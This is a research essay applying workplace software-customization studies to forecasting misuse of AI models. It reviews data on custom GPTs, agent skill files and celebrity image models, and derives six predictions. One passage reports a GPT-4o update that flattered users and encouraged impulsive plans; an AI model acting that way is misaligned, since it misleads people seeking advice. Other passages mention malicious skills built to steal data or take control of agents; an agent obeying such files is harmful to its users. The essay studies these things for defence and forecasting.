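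In 1995 Dourish proposed that systems should offer "accounts" of their own activity, and required them to be causally connected to what the system was doing so that the description could not diverge from the behaviour. Asking a model to explain its answer gives no such guarantee, because the explanation is more text from the same process and can be fluent but wrong. The software around the model can provide more reliable accounts. For example, many products list the tools an agent has called and let users read what memory has stored.

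People still appropriate chat models. It seems more likely that something else makes up for the lack of visibility than that visibility matters less than Dix thought. Mørch and colleagues list "explorative execution", running a program to see what happens, among the ways to make a system visible in use. With a chat model, an experiment takes seconds and costs almost nothing. But experiments show only what happened in the cases someone tried, and an agent may do part of its work where the user is not looking. Some of the harm a provider finds will therefore come from people who did not know what their own setup would do.

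### Whether a prompt is tailoring

A critic could object to the first row of the table on the grounds that typing a request into a chatbot is just using it, as typing a letter is using a word processor. If every prompt counts as tailoring, the word no longer distinguishes tailoring from ordinary use.

The older literature mostly supports the critic. In his thesis, *More Than WORDs*, Kahler reviews Henderson and Kyng's distinction between tailoring and use. People tailor a program when they change something stable about it, and they use it when they change the material they are working on. Henderson and Kyng admitted that some changes, such as changing a document's font, could be either. Kahler adds that a change with only an immediate effect counts as use. He also quotes an older distinction between a *flexible* system, whose generic parts different people can put to different uses, and a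 *tailorable* one, which people can change. By these tests, asking a model about a recipe is use of a flexible system, and saving an instruction is tailoring.

Many prompts fall between use and tailoring. A teacher might keep a page of marking instructions in a notes file and paste it into a new chat every morning. She treats the page as a stable part of the tool, although the provider receives it as an ordinary prompt each time. If she moves the same text into the saved instructions, it becomes tailoring by anyone's definition, and she could also put it unchanged in a custom assistant or a skill file. Kahler notes that the classification can also depend on the person. Someone who writes macros to speed up her own typing is tailoring the word processor, while someone who writes them mainly as a service to others is using it.

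The critic is right about most single prompts, but prompt wording should stay on the list because users can change it, and text that later becomes a lasting setup often starts as a prompt. The objection does show that the old findings about how rarely people tailor software don't carry over to prompts. Those findings concerned lasting changes, so they give no reason to expect unusual prompts to be rare.

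### What plain language does to the skill barrier

At the 1997 workshop, Mørch and his colleagues agreed that deep tailoring was often a barrier for ordinary users and suggested "high-level switches" as a remedy. A model that takes instructions in plain language offers something like a switch for anything a person can describe. Coding agents now also let people who cannot program build an application on an API.

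Lack of skill was never the only reason people left their software unchanged. In Wendy Mackay's four-month study of 51 users of Unix software, as reported in Kahler's thesis, 63 percent gave lack of time as a reason for not tailoring it, while 33 percent said it was too hard to modify. Being able to change a model in plain language saves time and effort, but people still have to notice that a change is possible and decide that it is worth making. Kahler also describes a German state's office where everyone could have tailored a new search tool, but the staff thought it more sensible to leave the job to the clerk who looked after the computers. Making models easier to change may therefore increase the number of people who *could* change them much more than the number who do.

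Some of the skill needed also shifts from making a change to checking it, as it did for the people who customized Sreedhar's email assistant. Checking is still hard because models offer so little visibility, so a beginner can now put together a setup that only an expert could check.

For a provider worried about misuse, the loss of the skill barrier matters most in the lower rows of the table. Changes further down the table leave fainter traces and used to require more skill, so relatively few people could make the changes that providers see least. This accidental protection is weakening, which affects where misuse is likely to turn up. Fine-tuning the largest models is still too expensive for most people, but the hardware to fine-tune a small one may cost no more than a few months' subscription to a chatbot.

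## Tracing who invents a use and who copies it

Many people adopt a new use of a system by copying a colleague's settings or downloading a stranger's, rather than tailoring the system themselves. Wendy Mackay traced such copying through two organizations in *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990). Customization files suited this purpose because each one records how its owner likes to work, so the same lines on two machines suggest that one person copied from the other. Researchers have since counted what people publish on sites for sharing AI setups, where most authors and borrowers are strangers.

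### Email rules at a corporate laboratory

Mackay's first site was a laboratory of about 60 people at a large American company. Eighteen of them used Information Lens, the program that sorted email by rules, for at least three months. Six were computer scientists, nine were researchers from fields such as physics and anthropology, and three were managers. Mackay interviewed them every two or three months and regularly saved copies of their rules.

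Only four people gave others rules or advice about rules. One was Mackay, who supplied five sample rules for beginners. Another, the developer of the local version, advised about a third of the users but rarely gave them rules, because he had written his own to test the system. The most prolific rule writer, a "rule-guru", began experimenting as soon as the program was available and wrote almost 100 rules. Four colleagues copied his rule for deleting uninteresting messages, and three copied a pair of rules that kept one popular author's jokes and deleted everyone else's. The people who chose individual rules to copy were all programmers with between 6 and 62 rules of their own.

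One colleague copied the guru's entire set. He quickly found that it did not suit him and gave up the program for many months. He then returned from a trip and found the program useful for filtering the mail that had piled up.

The fourth person who shared rules had no computer training. He developed a colleague's strategy into a simpler set of rules than the technical staff used, then gave a complete copy to another non-technical colleague with similar needs, and the copy worked. Both borrowers took a whole set of rules, but only the second got one from somebody whose work resembled his own. Two cases are too few to show that this made the difference. Mackay moved to a larger site partly to find out what kind of people provide customizations for others.

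### Inventors, translators and borrowers at Project Athena

Project Athena was MIT's campus computing system, with more than 1,000 workstations. Fifty-one of its 80 or so staff, all Unix users, volunteered for the study. They mostly blamed a lack of time for not tailoring their software, but 78 percent had customized something. Only 11 percent had done so completely and systematically, and all of them were current or former programmers. More than three quarters of the staff had received files from other people when they joined.

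Mackay found that two kinds of people were responsible for most of the sharing. The inventors, whom she calls lead users in her thesis, were highly skilled programmers who tried new software first and customized it partly to learn how it worked. They left their files where anyone could copy them and did not ask whether others found them useful. The translators were usually less technical. They talked to colleagues to find out what each needed and made simpler files for particular tasks, often starting from an inventor's work. Nearly everybody borrowed files, and even the systems programmers had taken them from 1.8 people on average.

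| Staff at Athena | Number | Left their files open | Acted as translators | People borrowed from (average) | People lent to (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 10 | 20% | 20% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Secretaries | 5 | 0% | 0% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Systems programmers | 12 | 67% | 8% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Applications programmers | 8 | 63% | 38% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Other staff | 16 | 50% | 25% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
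| Everyone | 51 | 45% | 20% | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Systems programmers opened their files most often but seldom translated. Several liked open files because they did not have to talk to the people who copied the files. The applications programmers, whose technical skills varied widely, lent files to the most people. The percentages are rough because the groups are small. For example, the 8 percent of systems programmers who translated is one person.

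Nobody appointed the translators, and most groups had one at a time. When a newcomer to the video group showed interest in the job, the programmer who had done it for years stopped. Few managers knew that their staff exchanged files, and some staff got worse appraisals because sharing took time from their official work.

Translators also helped people get around decisions they disliked. When Athena replaced its standard window manager, the program that controls how windows look and behave, one translator emailed his group instructions for getting the old one back, and later sent instructions for making the new one act like the old. Of the 40 people in the study who faced the change, 78 percent found a way to keep working as before. These workarounds were harmless, but they show that a workaround can spread through the same people as a useful setting.

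Gantt and Nardi (1992), in *Gardeners and gurus*, found a similar role among users of computer-aided design (CAD) software. Every group had at least one local expert who helped the others customize and extend their programs. This "local developer" did the same kind of work as the rest of the group and was not a professional programmer or an outside consultant. Some workplaces had made the role official and given the expert time and resources for it, which generally seemed to work well. Translators thus appeared in quite different workplaces, though both studies were of organizations where people knew whom to ask.

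### Why borrowers rarely checked

In her thesis, *Users and Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay reports that people borrowed the most customization files when they first joined an organization, when they knew least about the software and what they would use it for. They rarely evaluated the files, some of which were years old. Borrowing saved them the time of learning to customize the software themselves, and checking the files carefully would have used up much of that time. The software also had no way to show which settings made a difference.

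The inventors could not correct the problem either, because they heard little or nothing about how their files worked for other people. Translators talked to their users, but their limited training made errors more likely, and they were the most likely to give files to newcomers. In Athena's administration group, a manager found that the translator's files were confusing and contained errors. She told her staff to ignore them and took over the job, but she never told the translator.

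Mackay suggested that software companies ship well-tested examples with the first release, because people tend to stick with the first setup they learn. At Athena, 78 percent of the staff had the same basic screen layout, so one poor default could have affected most of the organization. Mackay also wanted software to show people their own patterns of use.

### Sharing with strangers

By the 2010s people were publishing their customizations online. For *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems* (2017), Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt interviewed 20 active sharers, about five from each of four systems: the code editor Sublime Text, the game Minecraft, the application launcher Alfred, and IFTTT, a service that connects other services with rules of the form "if this, then that". Users of these systems could browse repositories of customizations instead of asking a colleague, and the repositories often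 displayed download counts or ratings.

The interviews revealed more roles than the office studies had. Sharers often acted as both inventor and translator, since they wrote a customization and then helped strangers use it. Some experienced Alfred users reviewed newcomers' work, even when they didn't plan to use it themselves. Other users reported faults, asked for new customizations or answered questions. In Minecraft, well-known YouTubers acted as publicizers by demonstrating modifications on video, and "packers" combined modifications into themed bundles and fixed the conflicts between them. Haraty and colleagues compare the packers to Mackay's translators, because both assemble other people's work into a set for a particular purpose.

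Forums and bug reports gave inventors the feedback they had lacked at Athena, but the interviewees did not always read the code they borrowed. They had little or no concern about using other people's customizations, and relied on human moderators, the author's reputation and the fact that anyone *could* read the code. Some also relied on popularity. One Minecraft player reasoned that a famous modification "can't be dangerous when so many people are playing it". All 20 interviewees came from lists of top sharers, so ordinary borrowers may have been more cautious, or may have understood less of what they were installing.

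A repository also gives a distorted picture of what people do. The interviewees did not share some customizations because these contained private information, suited only one person or seemed too simple to publish. Some IFTTT users did not search the repository, because making a new rule was as quick as finding an existing one. People probably do both with AI prompts, which are even easier to write. They also share prompts outside any repository, and identical text in many accounts may be the only trace of that sharing.

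### Counting shared AI setups

OpenAI's store for custom assistants, called GPTs, displays only a couple of hundred on its front page. To find more, *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched the store for each of 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024, then identified the GPTs whose names, descriptions or suggested questions openly broke OpenAI's rules. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) used a similar method to collect medical GPTs and examined a sample of 1,500.

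Skill files have spread quickly since late 2025. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned a sample of skills from two marketplaces and ran nearly all of them in an isolated environment. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a much larger collection, ran only the skills that looked suspicious, and counted those whose behaviour confirmed the suspicion.

Modified image models are the oldest of these setups. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models that makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a model-sharing site. The tag marks models that imitate a real, identifiable person, though some of these people were not famous.

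| Setups | Items | Authorship | Harmful or insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPTs, to October 2024 (Shen and colleagues) | 755,297 | 1,634 builders made the rule-breaking GPTs; 92% of them made only one, while one made 97 | 2,051 openly broke the rules (0.27%) |
| Medical GPTs, January 2026 (Ogundoyin and colleagues) | 6,233 | One author made 690; the top 20 made 26% | 49.8% of the 1,500 in the sample |
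| Skills from two marketplaces, summer 2026 (Pandey and colleagues) | 6,309 | 2,392 publishers; the median had one skill, the largest 266 | 5.4% malicious or suspicious; 49% carried a security risk |
| Skills in a larger collection (*Do Not Mention This to the User*) | 98,380 | One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| Image models of real people on Civitai, to December 2024 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 34,439 | 2,804 uploaders; half shared one model, one shared 975 | All imitate real people; no description that the researchers examined mentioned consent |

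The two results for custom GPTs, 0.27 percent and 49.8 percent, measure different things. Shen and colleagues counted only GPTs that advertised a forbidden purpose, and left out health advice because OpenAI's rules on it had become vague. Ogundoyin and colleagues included health advice and had a language model apply their own, more concrete version of the rules. The 1,000 most-used medical GPTs made up two thirds of their sample, and these broke the rules more often than the least-used ones (54.3 percent against 33.6 percent). The lower figure is best read as a minimum for the whole store, and the higher one as a strict assessment of a sensitive part of it.

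Estimates for skills vary just as widely. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged from 6 percent to 46.8 percent of skills. For 2,887 flagged cases, they checked whether the skill made sense as part of the software project it came from. Only 15 of these flagged cases, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious. Most of the scanners' warnings were therefore probably false alarms, although an attacker who built a convincing project around a malicious skill might pass the test.

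A skill can also be insecure without bad intent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced them in Claude Code, its programming agent. It found security weaknesses in about a quarter. Pandey and colleagues separate hostile skills from those that merely make it possible for an agent to do a lot of damage, for example by letting it run commands on the user's computer. The second group was much larger. About a third of the skills with any sign of malice were openly published tools for attacking computer systems, which security professionals also use.

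Hawkins and colleagues examined the more popular variants of two families of image models. They judged that 18 percent of those on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 4 percent of those on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. Nearly all the variants that imitated real people imitated women.

### Prolific authors and unchecked copies

As at Athena, a few people account for much of the sharing. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) reports that one repository held 12.9 percent of a collection of about 138,000 skill files, while 47 percent of repositories held only one file. The image models and medical GPTs show the same pattern. But how much an author publishes is a poor measure of invention. The builder who made 97 rule-breaking GPTs published them all within four hours and for the same purpose, so a provider that counted them separately would count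 one idea 97 times.

Most shared setups also attract few users. Of the medical GPTs, 86 percent had fewer than 100 conversations, and only 15 had 100,000 or more. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern across the whole store. Downloads from Civitai were less concentrated. Its models of real people were downloaded 14.9 million times, but the 100 most popular accounted for only about a tenth of these downloads, so removing those models would have left most of the demand in place.

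The old finding that borrowers rarely check what they copy seems to hold too, although the evidence is indirect. Skills spread mainly by copying, and *GitSkills* (2026) found that 50.5 percent of the files it collected from the code-sharing site GitHub were exact duplicates of another file. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) traced 3,709 cases in which people took a skill from a public registry into their own projects. In 53 percent, the owner never modified the skill afterwards. Some borrowers may have tested a file and left it unchanged because they were satisfied, so these figures don't measure how many people checked what they copied.

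People who copy a use can't rely on its popularity as a sign that it is accurate or safe. Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a medical GPT's accuracy and either its number of users or its reviews, though they based the accuracy scores on repeated answers to a single clinical question. In the skill marketplaces, Pandey and colleagues found that malice did not fall steadily with popularity, while security risk rose slightly because popular skills tend to do more.

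### Borrowers without translators

The translator is the part of the office pattern that fits AI setups least well. At Athena, most staff found the inventors' files too complicated, so somebody had to simplify them before they could spread. An agent, however, can follow a complicated skill for a user who has never read it. This may be one reason people copy so many skills unchanged, although many of the borrowers in these studies are programmers who could have managed without a translator. People who alter a borrowed skill mostly adapt it to their own computers and projects. If ordinary users can now take an inventor's work directly, a harmful use could spread without passing through a small group of helpers whom an office manager could have identified.

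Some authors also want to harm the people who copy from them. Athena's worst translator made mistakes, but people who write malicious skills intend to steal data or take control of an agent. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes hostile authors who upload many skills at once and republish the same one under new names. In these cases the borrower is the victim. When someone downloads an image model to make fake nude images of a classmate, the borrower is a willing user and the victim is the classmate, who may never learn that the model exists. Warning the borrower could stop the first kind of harm but would do little about the second.

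Borrowed setups can also change after someone has checked them. A few of Athena's staff linked to a colleague's file instead of copying it, so their settings changed whenever the colleague edited the file. Many skills now depend on outside software similarly. Of the skills that Pandey and colleagues found to rely on other packages, 99 percent used at least one without specifying a version, so a later update could change what the skill does. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installs.

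*Skill Constellations* (2026) found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week, so reviewers have some time to look at it. In the same study, inspecting the 100 repositories that a statistical model expected people to copy from prevented far more risky adoptions than inspecting the 100 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. But a third of the copies between agents' folders went from one company's agent to another's, so a provider that watches only its own users will miss some of the spread.

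A company that hosts the setups can remove them quickly. Two weeks after Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 rule-breaking GPTs to OpenAI, 1,316 were gone. Over the whole study, only five builders replaced a GPT that had disappeared. The marketplaces also took down all 157 confirmed malicious skills. Removing a GPT ends its use because it runs on OpenAI's computers, but a skill or an image model keeps working for everyone who has already downloaded it.

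## Deriving predictions about misuse

The CSCW findings can help a provider predict misuse only if people who want to cheat or hurt somebody adapt technology much as Mackay's office workers did. Some evidence from before language models suggests that they do.

### Harmful appropriation before AI

Most writing on appropriation is about uses that the writers admire. Salovaara (2008), in *Inventing New Uses for Tools*, admits to concentrating on the "sunny" side of appropriation, though he thinks that taking the user's viewpoint also makes unwanted uses easier to understand. In *Appropriating Technology*, Eglash describes how Bedouin in Egypt found that cassette players, which companies marketed for listening to other people's music, could also record. They taped their own songs, and a Bedouin pop star eventually emerged. But Eglash adds that neo-Nazi groups also "adapt and reinvent to gain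 power", and that appropriation has no inherent ethical advantage. He does not describe how those groups did it.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) draws on focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who help them. It lists 27 kinds of attack, many of which took little technical skill. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's phone. Some abusers read a partner's call history on the bill for a shared family plan, or tracked her with an ordinary app such as Find My Friends. Freed and colleagues call a person who does harm through the standard screens and menus a "UI-bound adversary".

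Abusive partners did not fit the usual threat models, which are accounts of who might attack a system and how. Designers had prepared for strangers, while an abusive partner may know the victim's passwords and legally own the device. Bellini, writing about programmes that work with abusers, argues that designers of tools against phishing and fraud mostly assume the attacker wants money, and so overlook someone who wants control. Abusers also use online forums to share tools and skills for monitoring a partner, according to research that Wilson (2021) reviews in *Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Abuse*.

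All the survivors in Freed's study were women who had sought help, and most had left the relationship, so the study cannot show how common each attack is. It also does not show who thought of an attack first. It does establish that people appropriate everyday functions to do serious harm.

These cases also show that surprising uses and hostile uses overlap, so it is a mistake to treat them as separate categories. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defines "unanticipated use" as a developer's failure to foresee a plausible use, and lists it apart from "malicious use". Using a friend-finding app to track one's wife, for example, could easily be both unanticipated and malicious.

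### When people change software and who finds new uses

In *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, Mackay (1991) mainly wanted to know when people who spend most of their time using software stop to change it, and what prompts them. She interviewed 51 people at MIT's Project Athena over four months that included a reorganization, an office move for more than half the staff and a major software upgrade. She asked about particular changes they had made and did not show them a list of possible reasons.

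The staff named 31 different triggers for customizing their software. The two most common, each cited by 43 percent, were a system change that made people want the old behaviour back and noticing that they kept repeating the same steps. Forty-one percent had customized when something became too annoying, and 39 percent after seeing "something neat" that a colleague did. Only 6 percent mentioned increasing their productivity. Mackay concluded that people often customize software to keep working as before, rather than to take advantage of new features.

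Her percentages are the share of people who mentioned a trigger. They don't show how much more often people customized after an upgrade than in a quiet month, and there were few quiet months to compare. Other research is consistent with her finding, however. *Learning about Appropriation from Information Systems Research* (Salovaara, 2011) reviews studies in which a mismatch between a technology and the work around it opened a "window of opportunity", when people were especially likely to find new uses.

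The best figures on who finds new uses come from a survey about digital cameras. Salovaara, Helfenstein and Oulasvirta (2011), in *Everyday Appropriations of Information Technology*, asked 2,379 people in Finland about eight non-obvious uses, such as scanning a document, lighting a dark room or seeing over a crowd. On average, 48 percent had tried a given use.

Respondents also reported how they had learned of each use. On average, 20.3 percent had discovered it themselves and 16.0 percent had learned it with or from others. Nearly a third could not remember, and most of the rest had never thought of it. Respondents tended to learn of different uses in the same way. Of the uses they could remember learning, 31.9 percent of respondents had discovered all of them themselves, and 24.1 percent had learned all of them with or from others.

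Personal characteristics predicted these differences moderately well at best. Together they explained 34 percent of the variation in how far people had adopted the uses (adjusted R² of 0.34). The strongest predictors included frequent use of a phone camera, a good understanding of the technology and a liking for exploration. The model for personal discovery fitted less well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.21, a rougher measure that can't be read as a share of variation. Personality tests on a separate sample of 103 people did not improve it.

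*What Explains Differences in Users' Inclination to Appropriate Technology for Unconventional Purposes?* (Salovaara, Helfenstein and colleagues, 2009) found that exchanging ideas with others was among the better predictors of appropriation in a preliminary analysis of casual photographers only, but it added almost nothing in the full sample. The respondents were not a random sample. Many came through camera clubs and photography websites, and almost half called themselves hobbyists. They were also recalling discoveries that were often years old.

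Even so, the survey fits poorly with the pattern at Athena, where a few people invented uses and many copied them. The difference is probably due to effort. Anyone can think of using a camera as a mirror and try it in a second, while a good set of email rules takes time to write. If so, many people will independently invent uses that take little effort, while those that take more will spread from a few sources. Typing a prompt usually takes little effort, as with the mirror, while writing a skill file is more like writing email rules.

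### Six predictions

No CSCW study makes predictions about the misuse of language models. The six predictions in the table are derived here from the studies' findings, so if one fails, the error may be in the derivation rather than in the original research.

| Name | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| PLACE | New misuse appears first where users can change and combine the most with the least skill | Allowing for the number of users, it appears first just as often in restricted products or in ones that take expert skill |
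| PEOPLE | Few people invent the setups that take effort to make, many copy them, and translators drive the spread | Most users build such setups independently, or the setups spread just as far when nobody simplifies them |
| COPYING | Setups travel almost unaltered and leave near-identical traces | Most people substantially rewrite a setup before using it |
| MOTIVE | Most misuse grows from ordinary needs and looks permitted in any single conversation | Most of it starts with a wish to do harm, or a reviewer can recognize it from one conversation |
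| TIMING | New misuse clusters after changes in the system or in users' circumstances | It appears at the same rate in quiet periods |
| DISPLACEMENT | Blocking a use moves it elsewhere | Most people who lose access give up the use altogether |

PLACE follows from Dix's observation that some designs leave more room for unexpected uses than others. Each tailoring option adds combinations to try, and more people can try them when less skill is required. New misuse should therefore appear in an agent with connected tools and borrowed skill files before it appears in a chatbot that only answers questions about train times. A fair test would compare base rates, because a popular product will produce more misuse simply by being used more. It would also have to account for visibility. Misuse of downloaded weights may occur first but be recorded last because the provider cannot see it.

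PEOPLE is based on Mackay's finding that a few inventors and translators did most of the sharing. Because of the camera survey, the prediction covers only setups that take some effort to make. Many people will probably think of the same one-line requests independently. The claim about translators is the least certain part, because agents may have made translators unnecessary.

COPYING rests on the finding that borrowers rarely check what they borrow. Someone who doesn't understand a setup has good reason to copy it unchanged, so the same text should turn up in many accounts. In *Design for Unintended Use*, Stolterman argues instead that a copied use "will not work the same way under two different circumstances" and that people have to redesign it. He was writing about online community systems and gives no data, and two users of the same chat model have more similar circumstances than two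 communities do. But a model can reword a setup in seconds. People who expect the provider to look for duplicates will probably have it do so, so COPYING should hold better for careless users than for professional criminals.

MOTIVE makes two claims that need separate tests. The first is that misuse starts from ordinary needs, as most of the changes at Athena did. The second is that misuse can't be identified from any single conversation, just as an abuser checking a partner's location looks the same on screen as a parent checking a child's. The abuser's individual actions would fit the second claim, but his wish for control would not fit the first. A forecaster also has to define "ordinary needs" in advance. If wanting money counts as one, nearly all fraud fits the first claim, which then becomes very hard to disprove.

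The premise of TIMING is that people change their software when something interrupts their routine. For a chat model, the interruption might be a new release, a new safeguard or a price rise, or an event in the user's life such as an examination or the loss of a job. But providers change their products constantly. If a company releases something every two weeks and the forecaster counts any misuse within 14 days of a release, every case will confirm the prediction. The forecaster has to choose in advance a few kinds of change and a short period after each, then compare misuse in those periods with misuse in the remaining weeks.

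The displacement prediction draws on the same study, in which Athena staff who lost a familiar function often rebuilt it. People whose use of a model is blocked still have the need behind it, so they look for another wording, account or model. But the Athena staff had to use a window manager every day, whereas a person who asked a chatbot for something forbidden out of curiosity may just lose interest. Displacement should be strongest where the need is pressing and an alternative is easy to use. Shen and colleagues' finding that builders rarely replaced a GPT that had disappeared counts somewhat against the prediction, but the researchers watched only OpenAI's store and would have missed anyone who moved to another service.

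None of the six predictions identifies the next misuse. The theory gives no reason to expect fake invoices rather than fake nude images. It also doesn't predict severity, because the number of people who copy a setup has little to do with how much harm each of them does. A lone person seeking help with a weapon could do more harm than a million shared passwords, yet might copy from nobody and leave no pattern across accounts. The predictions give a provider some idea of where and when to look, but the provider would need another method to decide which harms are worth looking for.

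### Starting from what a model can do

The best-known alternative is to start with a model's capabilities, then consider who might want to use them for harm and how much the model would help. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, took this approach. It argued that because the model wrote better text, which was harder to distinguish from a person's, it could advance harmful uses as well as beneficial ones.

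Developers and researchers now try to measure the extra help, which they call uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) is one example, concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These evaluations start from severity, which appropriation theory leaves out. They are less useful for predicting frequency, since a model's ability to do something does not show how many people will ask it to. They can also miss harm that takes almost no capability. For example, testing how powerful phones were would not have revealed the misuse of family phone plans.

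Capability-based forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check. If no attack follows, the forecast may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or it may have been luck.

### Asking people or models to list harms

Other methods are meant to identify possible harms before release. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes tools of this kind, including AHA!, which uses language models or crowd workers to write vignettes about how a system might hurt different people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act.

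Farsight works inside the tool where someone is writing a prompt for a new application. It finds news reports of AI incidents that resemble the prompt, and a language model suggests uses, the people they might affect and possible harms, all of which the user can edit. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 42 people who build prototypes by writing prompts. Participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. In an earlier session with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they normally thought about harm while writing prompts.

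Thinking of more harms is useful, but the study did not check whether any of them later occurred. Other work measures success in similar ways. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) graded the harms that language models generated on criteria such as coherence, relevance and plausibility. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) collected written scenarios about generative AI and the news from many people, and *ECHO* (2025) looks for links between biases in AI systems and harms, by setting and by the role of the person affected. These methods can supply the content that appropriation theory lacks, but judging harms by their plausibility can include some that never happen and miss some that do.

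RiskLens, a newer tool, compares a product with past AI incidents and recommends the ones that seem most relevant. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, used 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. Their system beat a generic alternative in 86.2 percent of comparisons, and in 85.3 percent when they tried it on products from the following twenty months. A language model decided which recommendations were more relevant, and people checked a sample. The result shows that the system's advantage lasted as new products appeared, but not that those products went on to have the incidents it recommended.

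### How expert lists compare with recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues come closer to testing what experts overlook. They extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the descriptions developers attach to models on Hugging Face, then compared them with 967 risks from research frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly news reports. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them too little weight. Fraud and manipulation received especially little attention. The subjects researchers stressed, such as governance and effects on society, accounted for fewer than 15 percent of incidents.

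Rao and colleagues suggest that the neglected harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on what people do. An account of user behaviour ought to help anticipate them, though nobody has shown that appropriation theory would have done so. The incident record is also biased, because a fraud is more likely to make the news than a slow change in who holds power. The researchers may therefore have been right about some harms that the database rarely captures.

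Security specialists' judgments do not closely match the incident record either. OWASP, a software-security organization, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications that use language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a vote by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 incidents. Agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the uncertainty interval included 0. However, 6,297 of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which record flaws in code far better than they record what users do. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the experts or the databases were further from the truth.

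*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told the US securities regulator. In half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The companies may well have foreseen more than they disclosed, because the law requires them to disclose risks that matter to investors. Their filings, like usage policies, are therefore an imperfect record of what they anticipated.

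None of these comparisons checks a dated forecast against what happened next, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They do give a provider reason to doubt that a longer list of harms would, by itself, direct its attention to the right places.

### The charge that the theory only explains afterwards

A sceptic could say that appropriation theory is no better, because it can explain any use after the fact, calling it appropriation if users do something strange and faithful adoption if they follow the instructions. Some of the theory's supporters sound doubtful about prediction. Salovaara wrote in 2008 that appropriation is "hardly predictable" and that it is difficult to know which parts of a situation will contribute to it. Stolterman thinks unintended use depends so much on the situation that general knowledge about it is probably impossible. Even in the camera survey, the researchers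 fitted their model to answers they already had, and it left about two thirds of the variation in adoption unexplained.

The charge is fair for particular uses. Xerox could not have predicted from CSCW research that people would send Christmas cards over its office video link. But such uses can still follow predictable patterns. Although Salovaara calls appropriation hard to predict, he notes in the same passage that it is more likely in unusual situations. This is a claim about timing that evidence could contradict, and the six predictions are claims of the same kind.

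Hindsight is a more serious problem. The predictions date from late 2026, after years of public reports of AI misuse, and anyone deriving them now will have some of those reports in mind. A prediction's failure on known cases is informative, but its success is weaker evidence because those cases may have shaped the prediction. A stronger test would fix the wording, dates and thresholds before anyone looked at new data, and compare the results with those of a simple rule such as "next month's misuse will look like last month's".

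A correct prediction would not always be evidence for the theory. A security engineer who had never heard of CSCW might well predict that flexible products attract more abuse and that blocked users go elsewhere. The predictions that draw most on the office studies are that borrowers leave setups unaltered and that translators drive the spread of those setups. If those two fail while the others hold, a provider could get most of the benefit from ordinary security experience.

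## Testing the predictions on misuse by ordinary users

Providers seldom publish forecasts of misuse, and even more rarely admit that one was wrong. OpenAI came close to doing both in March 2022, when it compared how it had expected people to use GPT-3 with how they actually used it.

### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and had paid most attention to influence operations, which are attempts by governments or other groups to sway public opinion, often with disguised propaganda. OpenAI recounts in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it therefore focused its rules and detection systems on misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model.

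OpenAI then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. The company had either not thought of such uses or not expected them to be so common.

As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of what GPT-3 could produce, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer texts later showed that the caps had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can draw attention to misleading content, might be the greater risk. A few sentences are also enough to advertise a fake cure.

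OpenAI gave no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether propaganda was rarer than the company had expected or other misuse was more common. Without counts or a description of how the spam spread, they can't use the case to test the six predictions either.

Providers have since published some figures on how people use their models. OpenAI has also found a different gap in its forecasts. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because the update flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test before release specifically tracked flattery, which matters most when people want advice about their own lives.

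### Companionship and emotional support

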